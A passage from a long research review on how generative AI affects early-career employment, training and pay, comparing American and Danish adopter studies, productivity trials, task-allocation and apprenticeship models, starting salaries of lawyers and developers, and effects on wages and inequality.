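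If a firm cuts hiring in anticipation of AI, the American test that treats it as an adopter throughout includes that cut, but the one that starts from the firm's first ad does not. Neither test detects the effect if firms that never adopt AI also hold back. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this kind of anticipatory freeze as one possible reason for the fall in early-career jobs in Denmark, along with the state of the economy.

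Early cuts in junior hiring can also make AI's lasting effect look too large. If firms cut because they expected more from AI than it delivered, they will have to hire juniors after all, and an estimate that ends in early 2025 will have measured a temporary drop.

#### Effects reach other firms

Comparing junior employment at adopters and other firms can understate or overstate the jobs lost to AI. If an adopter uses AI to win customers from a rival, and the rival cuts its trainee program, the adopter's junior employment looks healthy by comparison even though AI has eliminated junior jobs. The comparison overstates the loss if graduates whom adopters turn away find work at other firms, because junior employment then rises at those firms as it falls at adopters.

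That second effect cannot explain much of the American gap, because adopters employ only about an eighth of the juniors in the data. Even if every junior job lost at adopters reappeared at other firms, junior employment would rise by about 1% at those firms and fall by about 8%, instead of 9%, at adopters.

In Denmark, 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, and Humlum and Vestergaard argue that effects on the others are not much larger. In their model, adopters affect other firms only by changing their own hiring or pay, and neither changed. The 11 occupations together also kept a stable 20% of all hours worked in the economy. These are good reasons to doubt large spillovers in total employment, but a constant total is little evidence about the mix of beginners and experienced staff within it.

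Comparing whole regions avoids part of this problem, because it counts workers who move between firms in the same region. The Stanford study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues compares states and finds a 19% fall among the most exposed young workers where Claude use is highest. However, its usage figures come from a February 2026 release, so they measure AI use after most of the decline had happened.

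### Whether the American and Danish results conflict

The two studies would contradict each other if encouraging chatbot use and recruiting AI specialists were the same thing. If the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots had lost 9% of their early-career jobs relative to the others, their early-career share would have fallen by about 0.7 points, twice the largest fall consistent with the Danish estimates.

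But the two kinds of adoption differ a great deal. Nearly half of Danish employers encourage chatbot use, which a manager can do with a single email, while fewer than one in twenty-five American firms had advertised for someone to build AI into their work. An accountant who saves half an hour with a chatbot can spend it on other tasks, and the firm still needs its trainee. If the firm instead sets up a system that drafts every routine report, the trainee may have little left to do. Both results could then be right, with junior hiring falling only where firms reorganize work around AI.

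The evidence for this reading is incomplete. If deeper adoption reduced junior hiring, we would expect some sign of it at the Danish workplaces with company chatbots and training, but there is none. The American gap may come mainly from the kind of firm that adopts AI. More than half of the adopters are in information and professional services, and the gap opened before most of them had advertised for AI staff.

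The Danish study is the stronger evidence on ordinary chatbot use because it measures use directly and compares similar employers. It makes a large effect on junior hiring through 2024 unlikely. The American study is more informative about deeper adoption, but its 9% estimate probably includes some effects of the technology slump.

In both studies, the firms identified as adopters account for little of the overall decline in junior jobs. In Denmark, they account for less than a quarter of it. In the American data, they employ an eighth of juniors, so a 9% fall in their junior employment reduces the total by about 1%. If AI caused most of the decline among young workers, it must have done so mostly through firms the studies don't count as adopters, either because they use AI without advertising for specialists or because they cut hiring before using it.

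The effect may also have grown since these data were collected. The Danish records end in December 2024 and the American ones in March 2025, when coding agents that can carry out a whole task were only beginning to spread. The gap among young workers in the Stanford data has kept widening since then.

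## Why beginners and experienced workers fare differently

Early trials of AI at work often found that beginners gained the most. In the best-known case, an employer gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer support agents, who then resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 to 34% more, while the most experienced agents gained little, according to a summary of these trials by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

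Other early trials also found larger gains for weaker or less experienced workers. Among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI improved the performance of the weaker half by about 43% and of the stronger half by 17%. In field experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Junior developers gained 21 to 40% and senior ones 7 to 16%, according to *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026).

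In both customer service and software development, employment has fallen among young people and grown among older people, even though a tool that helps beginners most should make them better value for employers.

### Three forces on junior work

Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 Argentine adults to answer a boss's email about a business problem, and gave a randomly chosen group of them an AI assistant. Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the others. With AI, the gap shrank to 0.14. Everyone in a trial like this does the same task, but a firm gives new recruits simpler work than it gives experienced managers, and AI can often do that simpler work alone.

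Hosseini and Lichtinger built a model of this division of labor as part of their study of American firms that adopt AI. In the model, a firm needs many tasks, from simple to complex, and the advantage of experienced workers grows with complexity. The firm gives each task to whoever does it more cheaply, so juniors do everything up to some level of difficulty and seniors do the rest. AI then changes the amount of junior work through three forces:

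- AI takes over the simplest tasks, which juniors used to do. Trials miss this loss because every participant keeps the task.
- Juniors need fewer hours for the tasks they keep, because AI makes them faster.
- Juniors take on some tasks that seniors used to do, because AI helps juniors more and so narrows the gap between them.

Faster juniors may work more or fewer hours, depending on how easily the firm can substitute one task for another. A lawsuit needs one summary of each witness statement, however quickly a junior can write it, so faster writing means fewer hours. In the model, this ease of substitution is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If AI makes juniors more productive by a fraction δ, their hours on a remaining task change by a factor of ρ(1 + δ)^(σ − 1). The factor ρ is at most 1, because the firm also shifts toward the tasks that AI has made cheapest. With a productivity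 gain of 30% and σ = 0.5, (1 + δ)^(σ − 1) is 1.3^(−0.5), or 0.88, so hours fall by at least 12%. Hours can rise only if σ is greater than 1.

The more AI helps juniors relative to seniors, the more senior tasks move to juniors. Suppose seniors cost 1.5 times as much per hour as juniors, so juniors do every task at which seniors are less than 1.5 times as fast. If AI makes juniors 30% more productive and seniors 5%, juniors become the cheaper choice for tasks at which seniors used to be up to 1.5 × 1.30 / 1.05 = 1.86 times as fast. Few tasks fall between 1.5 and 1.86, and so few move, if the seniors' advantage rises steeply with difficulty. If AI helps both groups equally, no tasks move.

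The trials therefore don't contradict the employment data. They measure how much faster AI makes a junior at a given task, and a junior who works faster may get fewer hours.

### An example from a law firm

Suppose a legal matter needs 100 hours of junior work and 50 hours of senior work. AI takes over 25 of the junior hours, all document review, and juniors get 25% more done per hour in the other 75, so the matter now needs 60 junior hours. The table shows how much the number of matters would have to grow for each group to keep its total hours. It also includes a case in which juniors take over 10 hours of senior work and need 12 hours to do it.

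| | Junior hours per matter | Senior hours per matter | Growth that keeps junior work steady | Growth that keeps senior work steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 50 | – | – |
| AI takes over some junior tasks | 75 | 50 | 33% | 0% |
| Juniors also work faster | 60 | 50 | 67% | 0% |
| Juniors also take on senior tasks | 72 | 40 | 39% | 25% |

In the third row, junior work holds steady only if the number of matters grows by two-thirds, while any growth adds senior work. If the firm goes from 10 matters to 12, junior work falls from 1,000 hours to 720 and senior work rises from 500 to 600. The last row is much better for juniors, so how they fare depends heavily on whether they actually take on senior tasks.

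The model holds the firm's output fixed, so it excludes growth in the number of matters, which depends mainly on how clients respond to lower prices. It also leaves out the time seniors spend checking AI's work, which would add to their hours.

### Which of the forces appear in the data

Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that AI-exposed tasks became rarer in adopters' junior ads fits the first force. To see whether juniors were taking on senior work, they calculated how often each task had appeared in senior rather than junior ads before ChatGPT. Such a shift should have made typically senior tasks more common in adopters' junior ads, but the estimates are small and slightly negative.

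This test is too imprecise to settle the matter. Exposed tasks dropped out of adopters' junior ads at a rate of about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. The margin of error is wide enough that senior tasks could have moved into junior ads at a similar rate, up to nearly 5 points.

For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. Most respondents were chief executives or other senior managers. The survey asked each of them to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. For a randomly chosen half, the work consisted of standardized, clearly structured tasks. For the others, it required professional judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving.

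When the work was complex, managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also attached slightly more importance to human checks on AI's output, by 0.15 points. Rost and Stephany argue that complexity would make no difference if firms needed fewer beginners only because AI made each one more productive. The result suggests that beginners are vulnerable because of the tasks employers give them. But the managers were responding to a hypothetical case, and real hiring decisions also depend on budgets and on who applies.

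The same managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers over the next two years, though by less than their hiring of beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect an increase in experienced hiring. The managers' answers count against the idea that AI simply shifts jobs from juniors to seniors. Rost and Stephany also cite a study of job ads in 110 economies that did not find a clear divide between the two groups. Ads for exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but junior ads did not fall significantly more than senior ones.

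### Automation and complementary use

The Stanford payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues provides broader evidence because it separates handing Claude a whole task (automation) from working with its help (complementary use). The researchers scored each occupation on both kinds of use and on total use, then estimated how each score relates to employment growth with the other two held constant.

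The table gives the percentage difference in employment growth, from November 2022 to June 2026, that goes with a score one standard deviation higher.

| Age | Automation use | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

Heavier automation use is associated with about 10% lower employment among the youngest workers. The difference shrinks steadily with age and is statistically significant only for the two youngest groups. Complementary use is associated with a significant 2.4% gain in employment among workers in their forties and a marginally significant gain among those over 50. When the researchers repeated the analysis with Claude data from September 2025 to April 2026, the difference for the youngest workers was −8.4%, and the gain for workers in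 their forties was again 2.4%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence on how AI affects employment, and it is some of the best evidence that AI is partly responsible for the harm to beginners. High interest rates or remote work could hurt beginners in office jobs, but neither obviously explains why the harm would vary with how people use a chatbot. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a related pattern in the Claude data. In occupations that employ mostly juniors, people hand over the whole task in more than half of the conversations that fit either category, compared with 40% in occupations that employ mostly seniors.

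The payroll evidence has weaknesses too. The scores are for whole occupations, so they cannot establish that the tasks people hand to Claude are the ones beginners did. The March 2025 data behind the table cover people using Claude's consumer app, and employers may use AI differently. Tasks that are easy to hand to a chatbot may also be easy to send to a cheaper contractor abroad. The estimate also does not adjust for education, and that adjustment shrinks the study's main result most.

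The evidence that AI helps beginners where it complements them is also weak. The 1.6% gain for workers aged 22 to 25 is indistinguishable from zero, and in the later data it becomes a 1.0% loss.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the age groups differ because AI is best at codified knowledge, the kind taught in courses. New graduates have little other knowledge, while experienced workers also have tacit knowledge from doing the job, such as knowing when to doubt a client's account of events.

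To test this, the researchers scored each occupation on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score depends mainly on how much formal education the job requires, along with its use of subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score depends on required work experience and on-the-job training, along with activities such as resolving conflicts and coaching others. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge.

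When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the link between codified knowledge and slower entry-level growth was no longer significant. A weak market for graduates, unrelated to AI, would produce this result. But the test would almost certainly have given the same result whatever the cause, because the score for codified knowledge is largely a measure of required education, and comparing occupations with similar education removes most of the differences in that score.

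The link between tacit knowledge and growth for experienced workers remained after the adjustment, which supports half of the explanation. But the link may have less to do with AI than it seems. Mechanical knowledge counts toward the tacit score, so the score may partly identify skilled trades, where demand for experienced people could have grown for other reasons.

### Trials with newer tools

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of two AI tools with 127 students from two law schools, who are close to the beginners that firms hire. One tool was o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a legal assistant that looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. The students did six realistic assignments, and the researchers compared work done with each tool and without AI. According to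 LawNext (2025), a legal technology site, both tools substantially improved quality in four of the six.

Productivity rose in five of the six assignments, with statistically significant gains of 50 to 130%. An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gave ranges of about 38 to 115% for Vincent AI and 34 to 140% for o1-preview. Gains of 50 to 130% would cut 100 hours of work to between 67 and 43 hours, so the drop from 100 junior hours to 60 in the law firm example is within that range. But the trial used short assignments and left out the time a supervising lawyer would spend checking the result.

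*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. The quality gains were largest for the weakest students. Neither trial included experienced lawyers, so neither shows whether AI would help them as much.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on experienced software developers. Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, averaging about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed to use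 AI, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

In a trial of early 2025 AI tools, experienced developers working on code they knew well took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. The trial shows that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. It included no juniors, so it cannot show that AI helps beginners more.

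METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Either result could be due to chance. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR therefore treats its figures as very weak evidence of the size of the gain, but believes experienced developers were probably working faster with AI by early 2026.

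It is now unclear which developers gain most from AI. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, lists five studies in which juniors appear to benefit more, and reports conflicting findings for seniors. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 developers in which experienced developers made most of the gains and early-career developers gained little.

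One reason may be that the tools have become more independent. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) summarizes theoretical work by Ide and the economist Eduard Talamàs. In their models, AI that can only assist a person mostly helps those who know least, because it fills gaps in their knowledge, while AI that can do a whole task alone mostly helps those who know most, because they can direct it and check its work. The customer support assistant belongs to the first type, and coding agents come closer to the second.

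Beginners could fare worse if AI helps experienced workers as much as it helps beginners. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, juniors take on senior tasks only if AI helps them more than it helps seniors. Without that difference, the only one of the model's three forces that adds junior work disappears.

### Who trains the next generation

If firms stop hiring beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced people. Yet each firm has a reason to avoid paying for training, as the economist Gary Becker described, because workers can take widely useful skills to a rival. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano argues that professional firms solve this by giving beginners work that pays for their training. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI does the review, the firm loses that income and the associate may lose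 the practice. The law professor Nik Guggenberger told Axios that as AI takes over this work, junior lawyers will have no real material to train on.

*Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, models this bargain mathematically. Trainees who cannot pay for training work for less than their work is worth. AI does the simplest work almost for free, so trainees have to know more before they are worth anything to the firm. But AI also makes fully trained workers more productive, so there is more to gain from training them. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo, a professor of strategy, describes the result as "a race between the two."

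The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained worker divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is sure to be at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, the firm has less knowledge to sell, and further advances in AI could end the career path.

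A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid and can leave at any time to earn whatever their current skills are worth. To keep the trainee, the firm has to teach enough that staying is always worth at least as much as leaving, so the trainee's output must grow at the interest rate, r. Longer training gives the firm more years of free labor, but the trainee has to start at a lower skill level. If training lasts T years and a trained worker produces X a year, the firm's profit in today's money is T × X × e^(−rT). This is highest when T = 1/r, and the trainee then starts out producing X/e, or 37% of a trained worker's output.

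If AI cannot match someone at that 37% level, it does not change the bargain, and at an interest rate of 20%, training lasts five years. If AI can do whatever a half-trained worker can, the trainee has to start at 50%, training shrinks to about three and a half years, and the firm's profit falls by 6%. If AI reaches the 80% level, training lasts little more than a year and the profit falls by half. These figures leave out any increase in trained workers' output, which could make up for the loss.

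Nobody has measured the ratio for junior lawyers or developers, so we cannot yet use the model to predict whether firms will stop training them. In the model, the outcome depends on whether AI is improving faster at beginners' work than it is raising the output of experts. Garicano and Rayo suggest that graduates could start at a higher level if universities taught more general principles and judgment. Trainees could also agree to work for lower pay after their training, or governments could share the cost. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds firms up to 90% of wages for certified training.

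Beginners who do get hired may also learn less if they rely on AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers did a learning task with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they had not finished the task significantly faster. Developers who had handed the work to AI scored lowest. Cruces and colleagues found no such harm in their Argentine trial, where less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than others after losing access to it. The participants who used AI heavily and kept working hard at the problem did best afterward. The two trials tested different things over short periods, so they are weak evidence of what a beginner learns in several years on the job.

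Ide argues that AI can harm training even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. In his model, beginners acquire tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and end up as skilled as that expert. Suppose 10 top experts each employ 4 beginners, and less skilled experts employ another 60. If AI cuts the number of beginners each top expert needs to 3, 10 beginners must work for less skilled experts instead. All 100 still have jobs, and total output rises immediately. But only 30 people in the next generation will have trained with top experts, instead of 40, and they will train the generation after that.

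The effect reverses if AI saves top experts enough supervision time to take on more projects. If each expert handles 50% more projects, the number of beginners per expert rises from 3 to 4.5, and more people learn from the best. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better, but he acknowledges there is little direct evidence on where beginners end up. The Class of 2025's move from the largest American law firms toward midsize ones may be a sign of the harmful case. However, firms recruited most of that class before they used AI much, and a smaller firm is not necessarily a worse place to learn.

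## Are the affected workers among the highest paid?

Earlier waves of automation mostly reached middle- and low-skilled jobs, while exposure to AI is highest in white-collar ones. Exposure alone doesn't show that AI is hurting people near the top of the income distribution, since a 23-year-old bookkeeper and a chief executive both work in highly exposed occupations. An occupation's average pay can also differ from what its beginners earn and from what those beginners could expect to earn later.

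### Exposure and occupational pay

Some evidence suggests that the affected workers are among the highest paid. Hampole and colleagues studied firms' AI tools and found that tasks in occupations near the 90th percentile of pay are more exposed than tasks in other occupations. Their data mostly cover AI older than ChatGPT, but the 2023 exposure scores for language models are also higher for high-wage jobs than for low- and middle-wage ones. Similarly, Anthropic found 47% higher pay among the most exposed quarter of workers.

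The 47% pay gap depends heavily on the comparison group. Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose tasks barely appear in its data on Claude use, such as cooks, bartenders, dishwashers and lifeguards. If that group earned $50,000 on average, the exposed group would earn $73,500, which is comfortable but well below the highest salaries. Anthropic's ten most exposed occupations include computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers, whose pay differs greatly.

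On a newer measure, exposure peaks lower in the wage distribution. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* scores how well AI could learn a job's tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and gets a score for each attempt. The average score rises from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of the wage distribution to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth. Mid-level jobs score higher (42.9) than entry-level jobs (37.0) or executive jobs (34.2). The research group Equitable Growth finds only a slight positive correlation between overall exposure and earnings. Together these results suggest that exposure tends to be higher among people who earn more than average, but is not concentrated among the very highest paid.

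Exposed occupations also vary widely in pay. In the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the most exposed quintile includes chief executives, investment fund managers, bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks, telemarketers and medical secretaries. Lawyers, family doctors and financial managers are in the second most exposed quintile. Few 23-year-olds are chief executives or fund managers, so the young workers in the top quintile are probably concentrated in its lower-paid jobs.

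The decline also appears in exposed occupations where few workers have degrees, and there it extends to workers up to age 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a sign that experience protects people without degrees less than it protects graduates. Hampole and colleagues cite some research suggesting that generative AI may complement high-wage workers and that low-wage jobs face a greater risk of displacement.

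### What beginners earn

Beginners' pay can be compared with national earnings. In the second quarter of 2026, the median full-time employee earned $1,251 a week (about $65,000 over 52 weeks), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). The best-paid tenth earned at least $2,924 a week (about $152,000 over 52 weeks), according to *Employed full time* (2026) from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service.

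No official survey reports what software developers earn in their first job. The nearest substitute is the 10th percentile of developers' pay. A tenth of developers earned less than $82,460 in May 2025, according to Wagedex, a site that republishes federal wage data. This is only a rough guide, because some beginners earn more and some experienced developers in low-paying places earn less.

For lawyers, Gray and Taylor report the salaries of the Class of 2025.

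| | Annual pay | Multiple of the median full-time worker's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Median full-time worker | $65,000 | 1.0 |
| New lawyer, public interest (median) | $75,000 | 1.2 |
| Software developer, 10th percentile | $82,460 | 1.3 |
| New lawyer, firm of 1 to 10 lawyers (median) | $84,000 | 1.3 |
| New law graduate, all employers (median) | $100,000 | 1.5 |
| Software developer, median | $135,980 | 2.1 |
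| Start of the best-paid tenth of full-time workers | $152,000 | 2.3 |
| New lawyer at the usual large-firm salary | $225,000 | 3.5 |

Beginners in both professions therefore usually earn more than the typical American worker, but most earn far less than the top tenth. Even the median developer, who has years of experience, is not in the top tenth. Developers rank higher when occupations are compared instead of individual workers. Their median pay is higher than that of 94% of the 825 occupations Wagedex ranks. Many workers in the top tenth are the best-paid members of occupations that pay less on average.

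Of the affected workers, only some new lawyers are among the highest paid. Half of the salaries new lawyers reported are between $60,000 and $100,000, and 21.5% are $225,000, the usual starting salary at large firms. Few are near the mean of $128,412.

The 21.5% is probably too high for the class as a whole, because only 71.6% of graduates in full-time jobs lasting at least a year have a salary on record, and the record is more complete for large firms. The 22,715 known salaries imply about 31,700 such jobs, of which about 4,900 are known to pay $225,000. If none of the jobs with missing salaries paid that much, the share would be about 15%. So between about 15% and 21.5% of new graduates in these jobs start well inside the top tenth of American earners. Some large firms raised the starting salary to $235,000 in June 2026, after the survey.

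If AI leads the largest law firms to hire fewer graduates, the first lawyers to lose out would be among the best-paid beginners in the country. A graduate who instead joins a firm of ten lawyers would typically start on $84,000 a year, which is $141,000 less than at one of the largest firms but still more than the median worker earns. Such moves can also lower the median starting salary even if no firm cuts pay. The median starting salary in law firms fell by 3.1% for the Class of 2025, while medians held steady or rose in firms of almost every size. Gray and Taylor attribute the fall partly to large firms' smaller share of the jobs.

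### The cost of a late start

The claim that the affected workers are among the highest paid is more convincing about future income than current income. College graduates get much of their lifetime pay growth from moving up inside firms, starting in low-paid entry-level roles. A young developer on $82,000 earns a modest salary now but has a good chance of earning a high one later.

Suppose a developer starts on $82,000 and gets a $6,000 raise every year, reaching $136,000, today's median, in the tenth year. A second graduate cannot find a developer job, works in a shop for two years at $45,000, and then becomes a developer with the same starting salary and raises. The second graduate earns $80,000 less than the first over the two years in the shop, and $12,000 less in each of the next eight years. Those eight years add $96,000 to the loss, more than half of the total.

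This example assumes that pay will keep rising with experience as it does now. Missing out on an entry-level job will cost a graduate less than it appears to today if AI lowers the pay of experienced developers over the next decade, and more if AI makes them scarcer and more valuable. The example also leaves out graduates who never enter the profession, although they may lose the most.

### Whether pay has fallen

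Employers can respond to AI both by hiring fewer people and by paying them less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in inflation-adjusted base pay between more and less exposed workers of any age. They also looked separately at people who stayed in their jobs and at new hires, in case the loss of low-paid beginners had made a difference harder to see.

Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure, while pay grew slightly faster for older new hires in exposed jobs. These differences were small compared with the employment gap of roughly 20 points.

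Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares, which are largest in the best-paid exposed occupations. These records would therefore not show a freeze on share grants or a cut in commissions. They also cover only people who have jobs at the firms in the sample, so when a graduate takes a retail job instead of an office one, the office job's average pay does not change. The Census Bureau's research on new graduates does capture such moves, and it found that the earnings of the most exposed graduates fell by 13%.

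Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two possible reasons why base pay barely moved. Employers may be slow to change wages, or AI may push pay in both directions, as economists David Autor and Neil Thompson have argued. If AI takes over the simple part of a bookkeeper's job, fewer people are qualified for what remains, so pay can rise even as jobs disappear. If it takes over the expert part, more people can do the rest, and pay falls.

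*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) finds larger losses. The researchers studied industries that depend on office work, including finance, information and professional services, and ranked occupations by their 2023 exposure scores. They then compared more and less exposed occupations within the same industry and year, adjusting for how often each occupation's job ads offered remote work.

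In the government's survey of employers, hourly pay in the occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure had fallen behind pay in the one at the 10th percentile by 6.7% in 2024 and 4.9% in 2025. These are relative losses, so pay in the more exposed occupation may still have risen. Employment showed no detectable change.

Pay for new positions fell further. Azar and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm, using online profiles and job ads from Revelio Labs. By 2026, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of AI exposure was associated with 8.7% lower pay in job ads and 10.8% lower starting pay. The loss in starting pay was about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, and too small to distinguish from zero for senior ones.

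The size of these effects is uncertain. In the employer survey, Azar and colleagues give extra weight to some occupations to make the more and less exposed ones more comparable. The estimated effect shrinks by nearly three-quarters without this weighting and grows by about half with another version of it. Revelio also estimates most starting salaries, using job ads, salary websites, visa applications and a household survey. Advertised pay doesn't depend on Revelio's estimates and has fallen too, which gives some support to the finding, although firms don't always pay what they advertise.

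The pay losses do not vary with age the way the employment losses do. Among junior staff, Azar and colleagues found lower starting pay in every age group, with the largest estimated drop among people over 40. Junior here means low rank, as in Lambert and Schindler's data, so it includes a low-ranking 45-year-old claims clerk. If AI weakens the bargaining position of people in low-ranking office jobs, whatever their age, most of the workers who lose pay are not future high earners.

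The study also found that workers in exposed occupations change employers less often. The share who moved directly to another job each year was 2.8 percentage points lower at the 90th percentile of exposure than it would have been at the 10th, a fall of more than a quarter. The share who left and stayed out of work did not change noticeably. People often get raises by switching employers, so fewer moves can hold pay down without anyone losing a job. But the fall began in 2023, which raises the same timing problem as the evidence on hiring.

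Researchers disagree even about whether AI raises or lowers pay. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT came out. Part of that rise could come from firms employing fewer low-paid beginners. But Azar and colleagues found a decline in starting pay that barely changed when they adjusted for workers' education and experience.

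*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), from the investment firm Apollo, also estimates a pay loss, of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers in highly exposed occupations, or about $4,800 each. The study compares pay across occupations before and after 2023, controlling for permanent differences between occupations and for changes that affect all of them in a given year. A slump specific to technology firms could therefore be mistaken for an effect of AI unless the analysts removed it in some other way.

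In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no change in chatbot users' pay, but that result may not carry over to the United States. Collective bargaining sets pay for about 82% of Danish workers and about 12% of American workers, according to ProMarket, so Danish employers have less freedom to respond quickly.

The payroll records are the most accurate account of what firms pay, and they show little change. The evidence of lower pay for new junior staff is good enough to take seriously, but their pay has probably fallen by at most about 10% so far.

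### Who gains, and what it does to inequality

A pay cut for junior professionals can reduce inequality between occupations while increasing it within their own. Suppose senior accountants earn $130,000, junior accountants $80,000 and warehouse workers $50,000. If AI cuts junior accountants' pay by 7.5%, to $74,000, and leaves the others unchanged, junior accountants earn about 1.5 times as much as warehouse workers, down from 1.6 times. Senior accountants earn nearly 1.8 times as much as junior ones, up from 1.6 times.

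Lost jobs have a stronger effect than lower pay. In this example, a graduate who would have become a junior accountant but works in a warehouse instead loses $30,000 a year, five times the $6,000 pay cut. The losses also fall on fewer people. Two graduates with the same degree and grades can end up with very different incomes because only one was hired.

Many clerks and customer service staff earn middling wages. If most of the job losses fall on them, they may compete for lower-paid work in shops and warehouses. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* compares its results with the effects of earlier automation, which reduced the number of middle-income jobs and left more people at the top and bottom of the pay scale.

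AI could also reduce inequality by making well-paid occupations easier to enter. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) models two opposing effects on pay. AI lowers the expertise an occupation requires, so more people can do the work, which puts downward pressure on pay. It also makes workers more productive, which raises their pay. If the first effect is stronger, professions whose high salaries depend on scarce expertise have the most to lose. Licensing could protect lawyers from some of that competition, but developers have no similar protection.

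So far, national earnings figures are consistent with a slight narrowing of the gap between the highest-paid workers and the median. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the median full-time worker's weekly pay rose by 4.6%, while the threshold for the best-paid tenth rose by only 0.8%, from $2,901 to $2,924. The threshold fell from about 2.43 to 2.34 times the median and, with inflation at 3.9%, fell by about 3% in real terms. We would expect this if AI were holding down professional salaries, but many other things affect high pay, and one year is a short period. The figures are also volatile. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics release for the third quarter, the median was up only 1.5% on the year before, less than inflation.

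High earners may also gain more from using AI. In a Financial Times poll in April 2026, they used it far more than low earners did. Azar and colleagues found that new hires who listed generative AI skills on their profiles started on about 8 to 9% more than similar colleagues who did not. But in the same data, starting pay was lower where more of the workforce listed such skills, so individuals can earn a premium for AI skills while pay across their occupation falls. If the people who learn first are already well paid, the premium widens the gap between them and everyone else. Learning to use AI may not be what earns the premium, though, because people may list these skills because they are ambitious or work for better employers.

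Firm owners are the clearest potential winners. Hampole and colleagues found that adopting AI raised firms' revenue, productivity and profits, and they cite research that attributes higher profits from generative AI to lower labor costs. In their older data, well-paid exposed jobs did not lose ground overall, so owners did not gain at the expense of those jobs.

Azar and colleagues describe another way for owners to gain. When workers have fewer jobs to move to, a firm can pay them less without losing them. To measure this, they estimated how strongly resignations and other departures respond to pay. Among the most exposed fifth of workers, a 1% rise in pay reduced departures by about 5.2% before ChatGPT and by about 2.9% after.

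A standard formula converts this response into the gap between the revenue a worker adds and the worker's pay, as a share of pay. The gap is 1 divided by twice the response, which gives 9.7% before ChatGPT (1 / (2 × 5.16)) and 17.0% after it (1 / (2 × 2.95)). For a worker paid $80,000, the gap would rise from about $7,800 to $13,600. Azar and colleagues present this as an illustration, because the formula ignores bargaining, company pay scales and anything else that workers value in a job. Workers would also become less responsive to pay if hiring slowed for reasons unrelated to AI.

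If margins do widen like this, inequality will rise even when the workers who lose pay are professionals. Share ownership is far more unequal than wages, so money that moves from an analyst's salary to a firm's profits mostly goes to people richer than the analyst.

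## Will the pattern hold across the whole economy?

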